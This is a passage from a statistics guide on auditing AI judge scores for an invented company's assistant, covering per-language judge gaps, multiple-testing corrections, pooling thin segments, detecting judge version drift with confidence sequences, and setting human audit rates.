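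Combining segments can also save labels. The *Case Study* in the documentation of GLIDE, a software package for such estimates, used 568 conversations with AI agents from R-Judge, a safety benchmark that covers five application areas. Experts had marked 52% of the conversations unsafe, while the judge, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, marked 66%. A judge-assisted estimate that treated the areas as segments and used 100 expert labels was on average as precise as one from 157 expert labels alone. It was also more precise than two judge-assisted estimates that ignored the areas.

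### Many segments at once

A 95% interval excludes the true value one time in twenty. If the judge were right on average in each of 20 segments, the chance that at least one interval would exclude zero is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. With the 54 cells considered earlier, the chance would be 94%.

The simplest remedy is to divide the permitted error by the number of segments, as in the last column of the table. With 20 segments, each interval becomes 54% wider, and restoring the original width would take about 2.4 times as many audits. This is a reason to decide in advance which segments to test.

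If the company only needs to know which segments have a gap, it can use Holm's method, which flags at least as many segments as the Bonferroni correction with the same protection against false positives. The method sorts the segments by p-value, the probability of an estimate at least as far from zero as the observed one if the true gap were zero. For four segments, it compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/4, the next with 0.05/3 and so on, and stops at the first that exceeds its threshold. Swahili's p-value is far below 0.05/4. High-risk English is next at 0.09, which exceeds 0.05/3, so the company can claim a gap only in Swahili. The gaps of −0.04 are real in this example, but the month's audits don't prove that they exist.

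These calculations assume independent audits. Ameur and colleagues simulated eight equally good systems on 400 tasks, ten from each of 40 software repositories, where tasks from the same repository tend to succeed or fail together. Using Holm's method, they found at least one false difference in 18.8% of simulations when they treated the tasks as independent, and in 3.5% when they treated each repository as one unit. The company should likewise group answers from the same conversation before it calculates a standard error.

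As with the empathy ratings, the worst of many estimates also tends to be exaggerated. If 20 segments had the same true gap and 60 audits each, with a standard deviation of 0.5 for Y − F, the lowest estimate would typically be about 0.12 too low. *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026) describes a remedy from clinical trials, where the estimate for each group of patients also uses data from the other groups.

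### Pooling thin segments

Some segments will have too few audits to give a useful estimate on their own. Survey statisticians call this problem small area estimation. According to *Machine learning methods for finite population parameter estimation in survey sampling* (2026), they usually address it with a model that uses results from other areas or additional data. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) recommends such partial pooling for evaluations of language models, where questions fall naturally into tasks and tasks into broader subjects.

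The standard version is the Fay–Herriot model of 1979. Let d be the sampling variance of a segment's own estimate, and V the variance of the true gaps across segments. In its simplest form the pooled estimate is

γ × own estimate + (1 − γ) × average over segments, where γ = V/(V + d)

When a segment has many audits, d is small and the segment's estimate changes little, whereas the estimate for a segment with few audits moves most of the way to the average.

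Suppose the company later serves 20 languages. In 19 of them, the true gaps are scattered around −0.04 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and in Swahili the gap is still −0.30. The average over all 20 is −0.053, and V is 0.0056. The table treats both values as known and uses 0.5 as the standard deviation of Y − F.

| Audits per language | Weight on own estimate (γ) | Typical error in the 19 languages, own estimate | Typical error in the 19 languages, pooled | Average pooled estimate for Swahili (truth −0.30) |
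|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.31 | 0.112 | 0.050 | −0.13 |
| 60 | 0.57 | 0.065 | 0.043 | −0.19 |
| 300 | 0.87 | 0.029 | 0.026 | −0.27 |

With 20 audits per language, pooling more than halves the typical error in 19 languages but hides most of the problem in the twentieth. Pooling is still a clear success by the usual measure, mean squared error, which falls by about 70% over all 20 languages. A language with no audits would receive the average, −0.053.

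The pooled intervals also hide the failure. *Calibrating hierarchical Bayesian domain inference for a proportion* (2025) notes that such intervals reach their stated coverage on average over groups, but not within each group. In the example with 20 audits, they would contain the true gap about 99% of the time in the 19 ordinary languages and about 8% of the time in Swahili, yet the average of 94% looks fine. *Heterogeneity-adaptive shrinkage estimation and inference for linear panel models* (2026) attributes this to the model's assumption that a group far from all the others is very unlikely. A language where the judge has an undiscovered blind spot is such a group.

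Pooling is still defensible with so little data. Swahili's own estimate from 20 audits would be about 2.2 standard errors from the average, and there is a roughly 40% chance that luck alone would put at least one of 20 languages that far out. With 60 audits, it would be 3.8 standard errors away, which luck would almost never produce. A minimum audit rate therefore provides data that helps distinguish a real difference from luck, which no pooling formula can do.

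### Pooling on real data

Kawano and colleagues tested pooling on data whose true values they knew. On the phi-4 benchmark, moving each task type's estimate towards a common average barely improved on separate estimates. Most of the gain came from better information about what to expect in each type. Their best method used the share of earlier models that had answered each question correctly, and pooled most strongly among types from the same benchmark. It cut the typical error from 0.082 to 0.059.

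The PRISM analysis estimated average satisfaction for 63 combinations of model and conversation type. For the least precise quarter of these estimates, the 95% intervals averaged 15 points wide on the 100-point scale when each combination used only its own ratings. Adding a judge's scores and facts about the conversation reduced the average width to 12 points, and pooling reduced it to 7.

In the invented company, the judge's average score is 0.90 in both Spanish and Swahili, so a model that used only that average would predict the same gap in both.

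Li and Ignatiadis (2025), in *Prediction-Powered Adaptive Shrinkage Estimation*, pull each group's estimate towards the average of the model's predictions for that group, which here means pulling the judge gap towards zero. On Amazon reviews with a well-trained predictor, their method cut the mean squared error by 86% compared with human labels alone. But it improved the estimate in only 81% of groups, or 71% with a weaker predictor. In the 20-language example, pulling towards zero would give Swahili a gap of about −0.12.

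An evaluator can use the audits to check whether pooling helps. Kawano and colleagues set aside a fifth of the labels at a time, compare each method's estimates with those labels, and subtract the part of the difference due to sampling noise. On one PRISM sample, this ranked seven methods in the order of their true errors. But the score weights each group by its traffic, so failing only in Swahili would barely affect a method's score. To catch that failure, the company would have to look at the score for Swahili alone, which is noisy with so few audits.

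### Borrowing the prediction and keeping the correction

The augmented estimate is a safer way to use audits from other languages. The company can train the prediction m on audits from every language, then correct it in each language using only that language's audits. If Swahili is unlike the rest, its prediction will be poor and its interval wide, but the estimate will still be right on average.

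Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata (2026) developed this approach in *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research*. They applied it to 72 comparisons of whether a language model answers election questions differently when it is told the user's race or party. People rated 40 pairs of answers per comparison, with five ratings for each pair. For each comparison, the method learns from the other 71 how a judge's score translates into a human rating, then corrects the result with the comparison's own human ratings. This gave narrower intervals than using the judge's raw scores. They warn that averaging the corrections themselves across comparisons introduces bias even when the judge's errors differ only mildly between comparisons.

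They also prove that if the company already fits λ within each segment, learning a straight-line adjustment from other segments adds nothing in large samples. Only a curved relationship helps, for instance if the judge's scores are accurate up to 0.8 and inflated above it. In tests that used another model's scores as the truth, fitting λ made the intervals too narrow at small sample sizes, and fixing λ at 1 improved coverage.

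*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to stabilize estimates for segments with few human labels without using data from other segments. The method estimates the true failure rate and the judge's two error rates together, and keeps each error rate within a range that the segment's own human labels make plausible. If auditors found eight wrong Swahili answers and the judge had accepted seven of them, the range for α would be about 0.65 to 0.93. The segmented version had up to 30% lower mean squared error than the best competing method. The method introduces some bias when the true value of a judge error rate lies outside its range, which is a real possibility because the ranges are only 75% intervals.

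The invented company could sensibly report each segment's own weighted or augmented estimate wherever there are at least 60 audits. For a segment with fewer, such as Portuguese with 20 audits in a month, it can print the pooled estimate beside the segment's own, along with the number of audits. A reader who sees a pooled gap of −0.13 next to a Portuguese gap of −0.30 from 20 audits then knows that the pooled figure comes mostly from other languages.

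## Watching for change and acting on a bad segment

The invented company has now measured a Swahili judge gap of −0.30, with a half-width of 0.13. That figure describes one judge, one version of the assistant, one set of scoring instructions and one month's customers. The gap can change if any of these changes.

### What makes a measured gap go stale

A new version of the assistant can change the gap even when the judge stays the same. Suppose an update raises the true Swahili mean from 0.60 to 0.80. If the judge's error rates stay the same, it accepts fewer wrong answers because there are fewer of them, and the gap shrinks from −0.30 to −0.11. A company that kept subtracting 0.30 would underrate the assistant's Swahili answers by 0.19.

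Judges can also be worse at grading newer systems. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained judges on pairs of answers from older, weaker models and tested them on pairs from newer, stronger ones. On competition maths problems, accuracy fell for all three judge models under all three training methods. The judges also did worse on questions they hadn't seen in training, which matters when customers start asking about something new. These judges were fairly small models with special training, so a general-purpose judge may lose less accuracy.

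A change in the mix of customers moves the overall gap even if no segment's gap changes. For example, if Swahili grew from 1% to 10% of the company's traffic, the overall gap would go from −0.019 to −0.044. Updating each segment's share of traffic corrects this. A change in the mix within a segment is harder to correct, because the company may not record the characteristic that changed.

Scoring instructions also affect a judge's scores. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) gave the same judge a stricter prompt, and its average scores for summaries fell by 0.10 to 0.23, depending on the criterion.

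### What happens when a judge is updated

Guo (2026, *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*) had successive models review papers submitted to ICLR 2027, a machine-learning conference. The share of papers the model would accept fell by 52 percentage points from Claude Opus 4.6 to Opus 5.5 on 183 randomly drawn submissions. Two versions of Google's Gemini differed by 53 points on 60 submissions. In a smaller sample, Opus 4.6 favoured accepting 82% of papers and Opus 5.5 favoured accepting 12%, while human reviewers favoured acceptance in 31% of their reviews. If the human reviews count as the truth, the judge gap went from −0.51 with Opus 4.6 to +0.19 with Opus 5.5.

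The two Opus versions still ranked papers similarly, with a correlation of 0.73 on another 57 papers. A company that monitored only correlation could have missed the change.

Updating a judge can make it stricter or more lenient. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) compared five pairs of older and newer judges on 977 Brazilian exam essays, marked from 0 to 1,000. The newer judge's average score was lower in three pairs and higher in two. The largest shift, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6, was a drop of 133 points, or 0.133 on the scale used here.

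An update can also break a judge on only one kind of output. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, found that Mistral Small 3.2 gave the same score to 93% of 300 research proposals, although its written comments still differed between proposals. On code reviews, the same version could still distinguish good work from bad. A check on one segment is therefore weak evidence about the others.

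Some judge updates change accuracy very little. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, compared successive releases of the MiniMax model as judges and found no significant change in accuracy in any of nine tests. The largest difference was 0.022. The judge gap can still change when accuracy doesn't, but this result is a reason to test each update before assuming it did harm.

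### How long a change stays unseen

If a segment's audits arrive at the floor rate, p, then

months until a change can show = audits needed / (p × outputs per month)

For Swahili, with 1,000 outputs a month and 60 audits needed:

| Floor | Audits a month | Months to reach 60 | Wrong answers sent meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 6 | 2,400 |
| 3% | 30 | 2 | 800 |
| 6% | 60 | 1 | 400 |

Routine English gets more than 1,500 audits a month under the company's simple plan, so it reaches 60 in little more than a day. Late reviews add to all of these delays.

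Sixty new audits are enough to estimate the new gap to within about 0.13. Showing that it differs from the old gap is harder, because the old estimate is uncertain too. With 60 audits before the change and 60 after, the company has an 80% chance of detecting a change only if the gap moves by about 0.26. To detect a move of 0.13 with the same probability, it would need about 230 audits before the change and 230 after. Collecting the later 230 at the 6% floor would take nearly four months.

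Pooling segments to get more audits doesn't help. Li simulated a decline confined to one topic and one scoring criterion. A monitor that combined all topics never detected the decline at any of three sampling rates, while a monitor with a separate test for each topic did.

### Re-scoring answers that people have already audited

The company can detect a change in the judge much faster by having the current judge rescore last month's 60 audited Swahili answers, which costs 60 cents. The answers and their verified outcomes are fixed, so any shift in the scores beyond the judge's usual run-to-run variation must come from a change in the judge. The company can then compute the new gap immediately, using the audit probabilities already in the log.

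Comparing two versions on the same outputs also removes most of the sampling noise. In Sunkavalli's data, re-scoring 20 fixed essays detected four of the five version changes at least 86% of the time. Detecting the smallest change, 19 points, took about 100 essays. Providers do not always announce updates, so the company should repeat the check on a schedule.

Li combined this check with ordinary monitoring to tell whether the system had got worse or the judge had changed. The method keeps 200 items that people have scored, and the judge re-scores one of them for every five items in the stream. In tests with a real switch from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, the method correctly attributed the change to the judge in all 60 runs on chatbot answers and 50 of 60 on summaries. With 50 human-scored items and one re-score for every twenty items in the stream, it did so in 4 of 60 runs on each.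 Detecting the switch took many re-scores because it raised most scores by only 0.02 to 0.07.

Fixed answers cannot reveal that the assistant has become worse, since they never change. The company still needs new audits for that.

### Why daily checks mislead

An ordinary 95% interval is designed to be checked only once. Each time staff recalculate it from the running average, there is another chance that it will miss the true gap. If they recalculate the Swahili interval every day for 30 days and the true gap never changes, at least one of the 30 intervals will miss it in roughly 28% of months.

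Ameur and colleagues tested this on 200 simulated streams of agent runs, checking the intervals after every run up to 3,000. The ordinary intervals contained the true success rate at every check in 53.5% of streams. Intervals from a confidence sequence, a method designed to be valid at every check, did so in 99.5%.

Li found the same problem with a common way of monitoring a judge: running a standard significance test on a rolling window each time a new score arrives. This test raised a false alarm in 75% of streams where nothing had changed, compared with 3% for a method that accounts for repeated testing.

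A confidence sequence can be built from bets. For each possible true mean θ, imagine a gambler who starts with 1 and bets that θ is wrong. After each output, the gambler's wealth is multiplied by

1 + λ × [m + (A/π)(Y − m) − θ]

where λ is the size of the bet and the first two terms in the brackets are the output's contribution to the augmented estimate. If θ is the true mean, the brackets average zero, so the bets are fair and the chance that the wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The 95% interval at any moment contains every θ whose gambler still has less than 20. Ameur and colleagues average bets in both directions and of several sizes, so that the interval has two ends.

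The floor limits how quickly this evidence builds, because a very low floor forces very small bets. One audited output can change the brackets by as much as 1/p, so λ has to stay below p to keep a single audit from making the wealth negative.

Intervals that must be valid at every look are wider than intervals computed once at the end. In a simulation by Gao and colleagues with 10,000 items and a 20% audit rate, the interval was 0.034 wide when they looked once at the end and 0.054 wide when it had to be valid throughout. Narrowing the second interval to match the first would take about 2.5 times as many audits. At the same ratio, the half-width for Swahili would grow from 0.13 to 0.20, and with only 60 audits it would probably grow more.

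For a company that checks its figures only once a month, it is simpler to divide the permitted 5% error among the year's 12 reviews. This makes each interval 46% wider and gives a half-width of about 0.18 for 60 audits. Confidence sequences are more useful when staff watch a dashboard or want to stop auditing as soon as the answer is clear.

### When the target moves

Ameur and colleagues' guarantee assumes a stable target, meaning the expected outcome stays the same throughout. They note that this fails when someone updates the agent, when the stream mixes several agents, or when tasks come in related clusters. After an update, an interval that still includes the old data estimates a blend of the two versions and may not describe either one accurately.

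The usual remedy is to restart the interval at each version change, but some of the old audits may still be useful:

| What changed | Are the old verified outcomes still useful? | First step |
|---|---|---|
| Judge version or judge prompt | Yes | Re-score the audited answers |
| Assistant version | Only as history | Restart and raise the audit rate |
| Standard that the auditors apply | Only after auditors mark them again | Re-mark a random sample |
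| Mix of customers | Yes, if the log records what shifted | Recalculate with the new shares |

Frequent restarts make a low floor even less useful. By Guo's count, Anthropic released five versions of Opus between February and September 2026. A company that moved its assistant to each new version would restart every seven or eight weeks. It would collect about 17 Swahili audits per version at a 1% floor and about 100 at a 6% floor. A company that wants to limit its chance of error to 5% for the whole year also has to divide that 5% among the versions.

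If the target drifts gradually, there is no obvious moment to restart. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that tracks the average loss since monitoring began, using a few true labels and many labels from a judge or other model. It raises an alarm when the lower bound on this running average exceeds the upper bound on the starting loss by more than a chosen tolerance. The limit on false alarms holds however the data shift. The company could use the size of the judge's error, |Y − F|, as the loss.

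A running average responds slowly after a long stable period. If the judge's average error doubled from 0.20 to 0.40 after ten stable months, the running average would take more than three months to rise by 0.05, even without sampling error. Restarting the average every quarter would shorten the delay.

### Responding to a bad segment

Before looking at the results, the company should decide how large a gap it can tolerate. It can then choose among six responses:

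| Response | When it fits |
|---|---|
| More audits | The interval includes both tolerable and intolerable gaps |
| A corrected score | Only the segment's average matters, and nothing has changed since the audits |
| A different judge or rubric | The new version separates right from wrong on audited answers |
| Human grading | Individual scores matter and the segment is small enough |
| Separate reporting | The segment's figure is sound but unlike the overall one |
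| Withholding the claim | The audits are missing, too few or out of date |

Correcting a judge's scores improves their average much more than it improves individual scores. Sunkavalli adjusted each judge's scores using 100 human-marked essays. The typical error on other essays fell only from 191 points to 160, because the adjustment removed the average offset but not the judge's errors about particular essays. With a pass mark of 600, one judge had wrongly failed 56% of all essays. After the adjustment, it wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%.

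One correction may not even suit a whole segment. Zhang and Yang found that Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones, a difference that adding or subtracting a constant cannot undo. They suggest correcting the scores if just the average has moved, and re-scoring the outputs or keeping the old judge if the ranking has changed. If the new judge gives nearly everything the same score, they suggest not using it. In their tests, about 200 judge calls on a small set of fixed examples were enough to tell these cases apart, although they set the thresholds after seeing some of the data.

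Rewriting the instructions is easy to try but may not work. Guo told both Opus versions that the conference accepts about 30% of papers and asked them to rate accordingly. Opus 5.5's acceptance rate stayed at 12%, and Opus 4.6's moved further from the target, to 92%.

### The decision for Swahili

If the company tolerates gaps of up to 0.10 in either direction, the whole Swahili interval (−0.43 to −0.17) is outside the tolerance. More audits would narrow the interval but wouldn't change the decision. Halving the interval's width would take about 185 audits instead of 60.

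The judge's Swahili mean of 0.90 becomes 0.60 after correction, with a range from 0.47 to 0.73. The company can report that figure separately, but it shouldn't use corrected scores to find the bad answers, because the judge's approval barely raises the chance that a Swahili answer is right. If the judge accepts or rejects each answer at the rates given earlier, 62% of the answers it accepts are right, compared with 60% of all Swahili answers.

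Human grading is affordable in this case. Reviewing all 1,000 answers would cost $200 and take a little over eight hours a month, if the company can find someone to do it. Meanwhile, it can try other judges on the 60 audited answers, of which about 36 are right and 24 wrong. The current judge accepts about 33 of the right answers and 21 of the wrong ones. A judge that accepted 32 of the right answers and only 2 of the wrong ones would be clearly better, with a gap close to zero. The company should confirm such a result on new audits, in case it was luck.

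None of this improves the assistant. Even at the top of the range, more than a quarter of its Swahili answers are wrong, so the company has good reason to send those customers to human staff until it fixes the problem. Without a Swahili reader, the company would have to avoid making any claim about the assistant's quality in Swahili.

If the estimate had been −0.12 with the same half-width, the interval would have run from −0.25 to +0.01, and the right first response would have been more audits.

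### Raising and lowering a floor

A floor can rise quickly when evidence of a problem appears. Li tested a rule that does this automatically:

audit probability = floor + (1 − floor) × (current wealth / alarm threshold)

The wealth comes from bets like those above, placed against the claim that quality has stayed acceptable. With a 6% floor, a wealth of 5 and a threshold of 20, the audit probability rises to about 30%. The rule uses only past results, so the guarantee against false alarms still holds. It needed fewer audits than a fixed rate but detected declines more slowly, and on the faintest declines it did no better than a fixed rate with the same number of audits. Li's extra checks came from a stronger model, which can handle a sudden increase, but a lone Swahili reader may not be able to do 300 audits in a month, so the company needs a cap on audits.

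The company should wait longer before lowering a floor than before raising one. It could cut the Swahili floor from 6% to 3% if a better judge kept the whole interval within the tolerated range for several months, no update was due, and a delay of two months instead of one was acceptable. It should raise the floor again when the assistant next changes. Changing the floor doesn't bias the weighted estimate, because past audits keep their recorded probabilities.

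The floor should not go to zero while the company still makes claims about the segment or about an overall average that includes it. At zero, the delay formula gives an infinite delay, so audits would never reveal a change in the assistant. Re-scoring old answers would reveal only changes in the judge. Zero becomes reasonable once the company closes the service, or excludes it from every published figure and says so.

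### Starting a new segment

A new segment has no audit history, so it should start with a high audit probability. Suppose the company launches in French and expects 2,000 outputs a month:

| Stage | Audit probability | Expected audits |
|---|---|---|
| First 60 outputs, about one day | 100% | 60 |
| Rest of the first month | 10% | 194 |
| Each later month, if the gap is tolerable | 3% | 60 |

Audits on the first day can reveal a serious failure before it affects many customers. But the first customers may be unusual, so the company needs the rest of the month to estimate the gap. Weighting corrects for the difference in audit rates. By the end of the month, the half-width would be about 0.07.

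The company should set the length of the first two stages in advance, either as a number of outputs or as an end date. If staff instead check daily and lower the audit rate as soon as the gap looks small, they will sometimes act on a gap that is small only by chance, and they need a confidence sequence to guard against that. A segment whose interval still crosses the tolerated limit after a month should stay at a 10% audit rate.
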